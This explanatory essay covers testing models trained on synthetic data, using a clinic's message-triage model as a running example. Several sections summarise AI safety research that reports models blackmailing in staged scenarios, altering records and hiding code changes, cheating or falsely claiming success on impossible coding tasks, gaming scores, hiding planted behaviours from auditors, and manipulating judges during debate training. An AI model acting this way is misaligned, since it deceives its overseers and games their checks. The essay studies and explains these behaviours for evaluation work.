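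These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Five messages from one patient provide less evidence than five from different patients. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) handle this by repeatedly redrawing whole scenarios at random to see how much the score varies. They work at the software company Softplan and design small models that make one organisation's routine decisions, such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a letter from a court. Their protocol also requires fixing the measures and decision rules in advance, having an expert review the synthetic material, and then opening the held-out data once.

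Antunes and colleagues' first trial with real legal documents shows how a high agreement figure can mislead. The model sorted 9,092 documents into 28 types and agreed with the existing labels 91.2% of the time. They point out that this figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the labels came from another language model. A much simpler classifier based on word counts reached 90.2%. These overall figures don't show the larger difference in the rare types, where the new model's average F1 was 0.75 and the simple classifier's was 0.37.

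### Pairs of cases

Suppose the clinic's model has learned to recommend a call whenever a patient sounds alarmed. Most patients with urgent problems do sound alarmed, so the reference set might give this result:

| Messages | Number | Nurses | Model | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, alarmed | 85 | call | call | 85 |
| Urgent, understated | 15 | call | wait | 0 |
| Not urgent, alarmed | 20 | wait | call | 0 |
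| Not urgent, plain | 180 | wait | wait | 180 |
| Total | 300 | | | 265 (88%) |

The model's labels match the nurses' on 88% of messages, including 85 of the 100 urgent ones, without using any medical facts. The clinic can see the problem in this table only because someone sorted the messages by tone.

To test for it directly, the clinic takes 40 plain messages that need no call and edits each in three ways, so that each edited message forms a pair with the original:

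| Edit | Right response | Model that judges the facts | Model that judges the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a decisive fact calmly, such as a fall this morning | change to "call" | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Keep the facts but sound alarmed | no change | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Add a line about a holiday | no change | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The tone model fails completely on the first two edits. A real model that relied partly on tone would fail on some messages and pass on others. The holiday edit detects a different fault, which is reacting to any change at all. A pair should count as right only if both answers are right, because a model that always answers "call" gets one of the two messages right whenever the decisive fact changes.

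A nurse should check the edited messages before seeing the model's answers, since an edit can change more than the designer intended. For example, "I fell this morning" may read as a joke in an otherwise cheerful note. With forty pairs, a score of 90% has a wide margin of error, about 9 points either way. The pairs also test only whether the model responds to facts that someone thought to change, not whether it would call at the right point when a patient's symptoms gradually get worse.

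Irrelevant changes can affect a model's answers without affecting its accuracy. Antunes and colleagues shuffled the answer options in 905 questions for a small Qwen model that had not been trained for the task. Its accuracy was 28.7% in one order and 28.1% in the other, but it changed its answer on 41% of the questions. Their own model never changed its answer because its design prevents the order of the options from influencing it. No such design exists for medical content, and Antunes and colleagues acknowledge that short, natural additions to a text can still reverse the answers of models like theirs.

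### Guards against shortcuts in the data

The clinic can also look for shortcuts before training. Antunes and colleagues describe a procedure in which a simple classifier predicts the right answer from surface features alone, such as text length or the presence of a phrase. They compare its score with the scores it would get if the answers were shuffled. If it does better than that, the surface features reveal the answer, and the designers rewrite the material. They also plant a shortcut to confirm that the check can find one.

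Some surface features carry real information. If a court letter doesn't name the legal office's institution as a party, that is good reason to conclude that the letter doesn't concern the institution. Antunes and colleagues allow such a feature to predict that answer but no other. They also use separate phrases and templates for training and testing, so a model can't score well by remembering that a certain phrase meant "injunction granted".

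The clinic could run this check on length, punctuation, age and time of day in an afternoon. But these guards remove only known shortcuts, and Antunes and colleagues say the guards "cannot certify realism". A check on punctuation might not detect tone, and a set of messages can pass every check and still be unlike what patients write. Clean data also can't remove a habit the model already had, so the clinic still needs the real messages and the edited pairs.

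### Cases that differ from the training data

An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ in kind from the training cases. For the clinic, these might be messages from a daughter writing about her father, from someone who speaks little English, or from patients of a different clinic. Having three nurses decide each of fifty such messages would take 7.5 hours of their time. Unfamiliar messages may be harder to judge, so the clinic should also check how far the nurses' agreement with each other falls. If it drops from 80% to 70% and the model's agreement with them drops by the same amount, the model has probably handled the change as well as the nurses have.

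*Teaching Claude Why* has the most thorough published set of such tests for synthetic data that teaches judgment. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on several kinds of data, which reduced blackmail and similar misconduct in fictional scenarios. They then tested whether the models had learned more than how to pass those scenarios.

The first evidence came from a held-out automated audit that covered many other kinds of misconduct. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests lowered the misconduct rate on the tests but not on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without removing much of it. The released models fit this pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude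 Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the held-out audit is better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether models trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution had merely memorised its contents. The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. They take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. Reinforcement learning also improved recall but not the open-ended answers, which they could not explain. So if the clinic's model can recite the guideline, that doesn't prove the model applies it.

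In another test, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". They had learned what Claude was supposed to believe better than they had adopted those beliefs. The gap remained after further training on good answers, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. Similarly, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave the AI another name, though it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The clinic could compare the model's answers to "what does our guideline recommend for this patient?" and "should a nurse ring this patient today?", because only the second question resembles the model's actual job.

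The last check was whether the improvement would survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were trained first on documents about the constitution, then on either general examples, examples of harmless behaviour, or answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The version without the documents improved, but the others kept their lead. Training with a different goal might still erode that lead.

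#### Whether the model only recognises a test

One objection to all of this evidence is that Claude's judgment may not have changed. Claude may only have become more likely to notice that a scenario is staged, and behave well for that reason.

The worry is reasonable because training can make a model more aware that it is being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some alignment training of OpenAI's o3 at least doubled this awareness. During the reinforcement learning of another, larger model, the rate rose from 2% early on to 20.6% later.

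The models in *Teaching Claude Why* couldn't have recognised the blackmail scenario from reading about it, because their pre-training ended before Anthropic published it, but they could still have noticed that it looked staged. Comparing the datasets gives a stronger reason to think that good results required more than recognising the tests. Thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, when they showed only the right action, helped far less than a much smaller set of advice to users, which looked nothing like the tests. If recognising the tests were enough, the scenarios resembling them should have helped most.

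The models' written reasoning gives some further support. In one published example, a model trained on the advice set considers five options, rejects blackmail because it is coercive, and never mentions a test. But this is a single example, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

The released Claude models don't settle the matter. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's report on that model, in which Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 and less often than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had trained the other two models, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios resembling the tests, so leaving out such training didn't clearly reduce the mentions. Anthropic had also removed parts of the training that had accidentally encouraged this kind of reasoning, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

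A model that passes one set of staged scenarios may still fail in ways those scenarios don't test. In a follow-up to its blackmail research, Anthropic searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was standing in for someone else.

The clinic can avoid most of this problem by running the model on every incoming message for a week while the nurses work as usual, without seeing its decisions. That gives 1,500 real messages, about 150 of them urgent, with nothing in them to indicate a test. Only one nurse decides on each message, so a senior nurse should review every message where the model's decision was to wait but the nurse rang.

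### Removing parts of the data

If the model passes these tests, the clinic may want to know which part of the data was responsible. It can find out with an ablation, which means removing one part, retraining the model and measuring the change. In *Teaching Claude Why*, this method showed that nearly all the benefit of the advice set came from rewriting the answers.

Results are easy to misread when several things change at once. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions that no task needed to their harmlessness training, and also made the system prompts longer and more varied. The model then improved faster on the blackmail scenarios. This suggests that earlier training had covered too few kinds of situation, but it doesn't show whether the tools or the prompts mattered more. It is also unclear why their stories about well-behaved AI systems helped. Many showed characters setting healthy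 boundaries or handling criticism calmly, but Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked just as well. To find out, someone would have to replace these stories with equally long ones that lack the psychological content.

The clinic could run ablations like these, using invented results:

| Training data | 100 set-aside messages | Both messages in a pair right |
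|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84% | 80% |
| Without the reasons | 83% | 62% |
| Without the paired cases | 84% | 35% |
| Without half of the ordinary synthetic messages | 83% | 78% |

No part of the training data seems to matter for ordinary messages, but leaving out the paired training cases lowers the score on the pairs by 45 points. A clinic that looked only at the results for ordinary messages (the second column) might drop its most useful examples to save money.

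When the clinic removes examples, it should replace them with the same number of ordinary ones. Otherwise it can't tell whether the content of the removed examples mattered or only their number. Training each version in this table three times, to allow for variation between random seeds, takes 12 runs, which is practical for a small model.

An ablation can also make a useful part seem unnecessary. If the reasons and the paired cases both teach the model to ignore tone, removing either one may change little, while removing both would make the model rely on tone again. If two parts each seem unnecessary, the clinic should train once without both before discarding them.

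### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, it did so for about 20% of a selected set of such questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humanity.

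The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it after fine-tuning on various synthetic datasets and after reinforcement learning. *Concept Influence* (2026) lists bad medical advice as one cause. That should concern a clinic whose training answers come from a model. However, the datasets in these experiments were deliberately bad, so the same result shouldn't be expected from a teacher model that makes occasional accidental errors.

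Mixing in good examples can hide the damage. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers added a hint of the sea, it sometimes gave harmful answers:

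| Question | Ordinary version | Version with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Dinner with historical figures | 0% | 1.4% (a seafood dinner) |
| Boredom on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (a fishing trip) |

The effect was larger with insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a piece of Python text, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. Further training on up to 10,000 good conversations also left a model that behaved well on the standard test but badly when the prompt resembled the code data. Misalignment may be confined to certain prompts even without benign data in training. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes the same kind of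 confinement in models trained only on harmful examples that contained a trigger.

These experiments matter for synthetic data because bad examples are usually a small part of a large set. If the teacher gave dangerous advice on one subject, a general safety test might find nothing. The clinic should therefore ask some of its unrelated questions in the format of the training messages, and some in prompts that mention subjects where the nurses found the teacher unreliable.

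A single misalignment rate can also hide what changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They express each change as a share of the room that was left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

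If a model's deception rate rises from 60% to 77%, the shift is 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.43. The same 17-point rise from a rate of zero would be a shift of 0.17. The formula therefore makes an increase look larger when the behaviour was already common, as deception was in these models.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The usual test, a set of eight questions from the original research, predicted the overall size of the shift fairly well but was much worse at showing which behaviour had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on those questions across the eight models, but it raised discrimination by an average of 0.18.

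To check that the bad answers caused the shift, Domingues and colleagues trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers, for 12 of the 13 datasets. Those models showed almost no shift. Ministral-3-14B shifted the most, but some of that may reflect lost ability, because it also lost nearly 7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. The researchers trained each combination once, so differences between similar models could be partly due to chance.

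*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, predicted how aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. If this holds more widely, developers may be able to identify in advance the questions most likely to produce misaligned answers and concentrate the audit on them.

A simple before-and-after comparison would cover the essentials for the clinic. The clinic could ask the original and trained models 200 questions unrelated to triage and score each kind of misconduct separately. It could then run the same test on a control model, trained on equally many ordinary answers to the same training messages. If the trained model does worse than the original but the control doesn't, the answers in the training data are the likely cause.

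### Auditing for behaviour nobody has named

A list of questions can reveal only the behaviour that somebody thought to test for. Researchers use open-ended audits to look for the rest, and have measured how often these audits find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models by planting one of 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 and training them not to admit it. One behaviour was flattery, another a secret loyalty to a country. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool:

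| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

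The improvement came from the helper model. When the agent had to use the same sampling methods by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. An agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool, either because it rarely calls the tool or because it can't tell the relevant clue from the noise.

Petri's average is low, but its summaries helped the agent identify excessive deference to users. The agent did so in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and in only 17 with chat alone. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries and in 60 without them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer opportunities for serious sabotage, so a clinic that used Petri would have to write its own scenarios.

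The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. It had only a modest advantage on behaviours learned from example conversations, and almost none when those models had also received the more effective training against confessing. Most synthetic data for expert judgment consists of examples, so developers who train on it should expect their models' behaviours to be harder to find. But they would not train a model for a clinic, for example, to conceal its faults, so the result for models trained against confessing is less relevant to them.

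In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe their own behaviour. They trained many copies of a model, each with a known habit, then trained one small add-on that made every copy report its habit when asked. They attached this add-on to the *AuditBench* models, which they had not used to train it. An agent given the resulting reports succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58.0% for theirs, so the improvement over existing methods may be very small.

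The reports also contain false alarms. For two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of the reports mentioned hiding, but so did 15.8% of the reports from models that weren't hiding anything. In another test, on a model trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model, 16 of 52 behaviours were revealed with the add-on and 2 without it. None of the add-on's reports mentioned the purpose that connected the behaviours. A clinic could similarly learn that its model recommends calling patients who write long messages, but not learn why.

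Perfect scores in this field also need checking. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a new auditing method worked on all seven *AuditBench* models in the experiment. The researchers had started with 13 models and kept only those that showed the planted behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it. This selection made the experiment cleaner but excluded the subtle behaviours that an auditor is most likely to miss.

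As a rough calculation, suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault, and an audit would find that fault 58% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls by roughly half, to 0.10 × 0.42 ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90), or about 4.5%. This assumes that someone has checked all ten of the agent's guesses and ruled them out, since the agent makes ten guesses even when the model has no fault.

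### Looking inside the model and tracing the cause

Internal methods examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the model from this activity, such as whether it is about to flatter the user. A persona vector is a direction in the activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can find one by comparing the model's activity when it shows the trait with when it doesn't.

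So far, these methods have worked less well for auditing than good prompting. The best internal method in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison found 44% of the planted behaviours. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations.

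They may be more useful for finding the training examples behind a fault. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the position of training data along a persona vector strongly predicts how far the model will acquire the trait. A developer could therefore score every example before training and read the ones that score highest for flattery. The paper extends this to preference training by comparing the model's activity on the accepted answer with its activity on the rejected one. It tests its method on an unwanted behaviour that nobody planted, which emerged from ordinary training on varied preferences. This is closer to the clinic's situation than *AuditBench* is. *Concept Influence* combines persona vectors with an older approach that estimates how much each example changed the model.

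Which training examples a tracing method identifies depends on how the developer describes the fault. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. They also planted phrases that led to a wrong answer only in certain contexts. With the same model and data, how well the method found the harmful examples depended on which behaviour they chose to trace. For the clinic, "too few calls" and "no call when the patient sounds calm" could point to different messages. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that a single tracing method may give an incomplete picture, and warns that somebody could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim.

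The clinic can test a suspected cause. If tracing identifies 300 messages, the clinic replaces them with ordinary ones, trains the model again and repeats the paired test. In a separate run, it should replace 300 random messages instead. If both runs improve the model equally, the tracing found nothing useful. If replacing the traced messages improves the model more, a nurse should read them, because the same mistake in the teacher's decisions may have affected other messages that the tracing didn't flag.

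## Training for tasks that experts cannot judge reliably

The clinic's tests all treat the nurses' decisions as the standard. That is reasonable when the nurses only disagree with each other, but not if they all underrate polite, understated messages, because a model that rated those messages correctly would score lower.

Training the model to get the nurses' approval also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose the model's replies start with 100 mistakes that a nurse would notice and 100 that no nurse would. If training removes 90 of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others, the total falls from 200 to 110, but the nurses miss 91% of the remaining mistakes instead of half. If a kind of mistake goes unnoticed and also makes replies more pleasant to read, training will make it more common.

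The clinic might still discover the problem from what happened to its patients. About 18,000 of its old messages led to no call. Suppose 900 of these were understated, and 45 of those patients were in hospital within two days, compared with 45 of the other 17,100. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the difference between 5% and 0.3% would be a strong sign that the nurses underrate understated messages. Thousands of outcomes can reveal a habit the nurses share, even though a single bad outcome can't show who judged well. Some tasks have no record of outcomes, so this check isn't possible for them.

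### The argument about automated safety research

Bowkis and colleagues discuss one such task. Some developers hope to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. People and agents would then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

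The argument starts from the fact that nobody can measure the property directly. A developer can't give a model the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models with planted faults, and somebody has to judge how much the results apply to the new model. People have often been bad at such judgments. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Later experiments corrected them, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

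The next premise concerns how to combine the evidence. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before any research, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.02%. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 11%. In that case, treating them as independent would understate the chance by a factor of several hundred, even if each paper is correct.

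Papers by AI agents probably overlap more than papers by people, because the agents share weights, training data and often the reward model used to train them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic started nine copies of a Claude agent on one research problem. Without separate directions, the copies soon concentrated on a few ideas. Giving each copy its own direction prevented this. The experiment didn't measure whether the copies made the same mistakes, but agents that try the same methods are likely to miss the same things.

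Bowkis and colleagues also expect reviewers to find agents' mistakes harder to spot than human ones. Training on approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents can make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, from which the model being tested could learn that it is in a test. There will also be far more papers to review, and some may contain arguments that people can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already misreport difficult work. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. But the testers caught these cases, so the claim that mistakes will become harder to detect is still a prediction.

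If the premises hold, an agent can't learn to make good safety assessments from human approval. Bowkis and colleagues see the two remaining options as training on an easier task and relying on the skill to transfer, or finding a way to improve the judgments.

#### Objections

Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much safety research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. His argument is fair for single experiments but weaker for the final assessment, where the difficulty is combining their results.

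A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong expects people to know that AI-written research is unreliable and to discount it. The main harm would then be wasted effort, since millions of AI-written papers would persuade people no more than thousands of human-written ones. Discounting helps only if people discount enough. In the example above, a reader who counts the ten papers as five still puts the chance of scheming at 0.8%, when it should be 11%.

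Another response is to automate only what benchmarks can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite the argument by Bowkis and colleagues as a reason to do this. They used agents to look for training methods that reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. For every fault, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark at a time, the improvement did not generalise. A person still has to decide whether the benchmarks together cover what makes a model dangerous.

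### Training on an easier task

A proxy task is related to the real task but easier to check. If the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the proxy could be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts them well may have learned what makes models lie, or it may have learned only how models behave in those tests, which won't help it design a good experiment if the tests measure honesty badly.

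The developer can't easily find out which, because that would require checking the model's work on the real task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how training generalises to predict the result, or get better at evaluating the real task.

For the clinic, a natural proxy would be predicting which patients end up in hospital. The hospital's records supply the answers, and the nurses' habits affect them only indirectly, because the nurses' calls change what happens to patients. If a nurse rang every dizzy patient and so few of them fell, a model could learn that dizziness is harmless. To find such errors, the clinic would need somebody who can judge the cases without relying on the records.

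#### The case that checkable tasks are enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about transfer. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on tasks that nobody can verify, and he answered that models already generalise substantially to them. He compares reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of texts and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and did much better. He expects reinforcement learning to improve in the same way as developers extend it from mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. He is still slightly unsure about work such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel.

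*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a forum post, mostly agrees but adds that models do worse on tasks they weren't trained on. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) cites earlier studies in which better reasoning also helped on tasks that don't seem to need it.

In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found limited transfer in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies learned from a program or model that compared their final answers with known ones, and others from a reward model based on human preferences. The chat score is a win rate judged by another model.

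| Training | Mathematics | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Questions from many fields, checked answers | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checked answers raised the chat score substantially, as Amodei would predict, but only about half as much as training on chat itself. Using a broader set of checkable questions helped slightly, but using more of them didn't, since another model trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3%. However, most of these questions were scientific or technical, and Amodei has a much wider range of tasks and much larger models in mind.

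The experiment also can't settle the disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues, because people judge chat reasonably well. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about writing. Models write well even though writing has no answer key, but developers can train them on people's reactions to it. Their skill at writing therefore doesn't show that skills transfer to tasks on which people's reactions are wrong.

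### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to study transfer by experiment, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model stands in for the fallible human and labels the training data. A larger model learns from those labels, and researchers measure whether it becomes better than its teacher. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

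If the teacher is right 70% of the time, a student trained on its labels 80%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the first student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the second student. The hope is that the student, which is the larger model, has already learned much of what the task requires, and that imperfect labels are enough to make it use that knowledge.

In a recent study by Wen and colleagues, the task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

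The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how well they scored, which wouldn't be possible in a real case. The correct labels therefore guided the search, even though the student never trained on them directly. The agents also exploited the scores by choosing lucky random seeds and by changing single predictions to work out the right answers. On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was usually right, which has nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Some shortcuts of this kind even passed the out-of-distribution tests.

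The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another method worked only on the mathematics. When Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' better methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

Other recent results are also mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) found that students consistently beat their weak teachers on interactive tasks, and recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when the kind of data changed, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its teachers. The paper's method, which learns which of several teachers to rely on, did over 30% better than the alternatives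 on such data.

For the clinic, the kind of mistakes the teacher makes matters. A strong student can disregard random mislabelling, but the nurses' habit with understated messages is a pattern that the student could easily learn. A small model's mistakes may not resemble those of experienced people, so success in these experiments is only weak evidence that a student would overcome the nurses' habit.

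### Splitting the judgment or arguing about it

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods for improving people's judgment of stronger models. One approach is to split a hard question into parts that people can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification as combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard one. The clinic could have a model list the symptoms in a message without its polite wording, then ask a nurse how urgent the list is. This might work well against the nurses' habit, because they would read "chest tight on the stairs since Sunday" without "sorry to bother you".

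In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support, since models were most persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This advantage doesn't help the judge when both models believe the same wrong answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. By design, about half started with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time,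 accuracy didn't improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real gains, but guessing would score 50%, so many people still chose wrongly after a debate. Results for model judges were mixed, with GPT-5.2 improving from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 falling from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the inconsistency. In the paper's version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The critic improved the judge's labels by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.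 Further rebuttals after the first critique made no difference. The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but the clinic could test whether both conditions hold on 100 messages before paying for debates.

#### Debate during training

A judge that assesses ordinary arguments reliably may fail when a model is trained for thousands of steps to persuade it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker Gemini judge that had no access to the answers. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to make wrong solutions look right.

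In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. If the judge gives a solution a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r, so the solver and critic gain only at each other's expense. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training with the correct answers, so debate recovered 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with further training. This stability matters more than two extra points of accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

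In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think that, by default, such training probably produces a critic that manipulates the judge.

#### Parts that still need judgment

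Researchers can measure whether debate works in mathematics, code and logic because questions in those fields have right answers. A safety assessment can be split into questions such as "How much can we learn about the new model from this experiment on a deliberately faulty one?", but experts may disagree about that too. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often this is true.

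Putting the parts back together is also hard. Debate works best on a chain of deductions, where one broken step refutes the conclusion, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other. Ten separate debates could establish that each of the ten papers is sound without revealing that they all depend on one assumption. An agent could reduce the problem by selecting a few key papers, but the assessment would then depend on its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new studies that summarise a large body of work, and scoring them by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to check, though a mistake that runs through the original work would presumably remain in the new studies.

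### Two substitutes for the right answer

To compare these methods, researchers need tasks that resemble the hard ones but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds.

One option is to use a task that experts can judge and other people can't. Non-experts attempt it with a model's help, and researchers compare their answers with the experts'. Kenton and colleagues trace this design, known as sandwiching, to work from 2021 and 2022. The clinic could ask its receptionists to decide 100 messages from the reference set, with and without a debate between two models, and count how often they match the nurses. This would test whether debate helps people who lack knowledge. It would be weaker evidence about the nurses' own habit, because a receptionist knows she isn't a nurse and may accept correction more readily than an expert who feels sure.

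The other is finished research whose results appeared after the model's training data ends, so the answer exists but the model can't have read it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used 1,585 pairs of ideas from such research to test predictions of which idea in each pair had worked better. In language research, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search for papers was right 64.4% of the time. Training on outcomes produced better judgment than the experts had, which training on their opinions is unlikely to have done.

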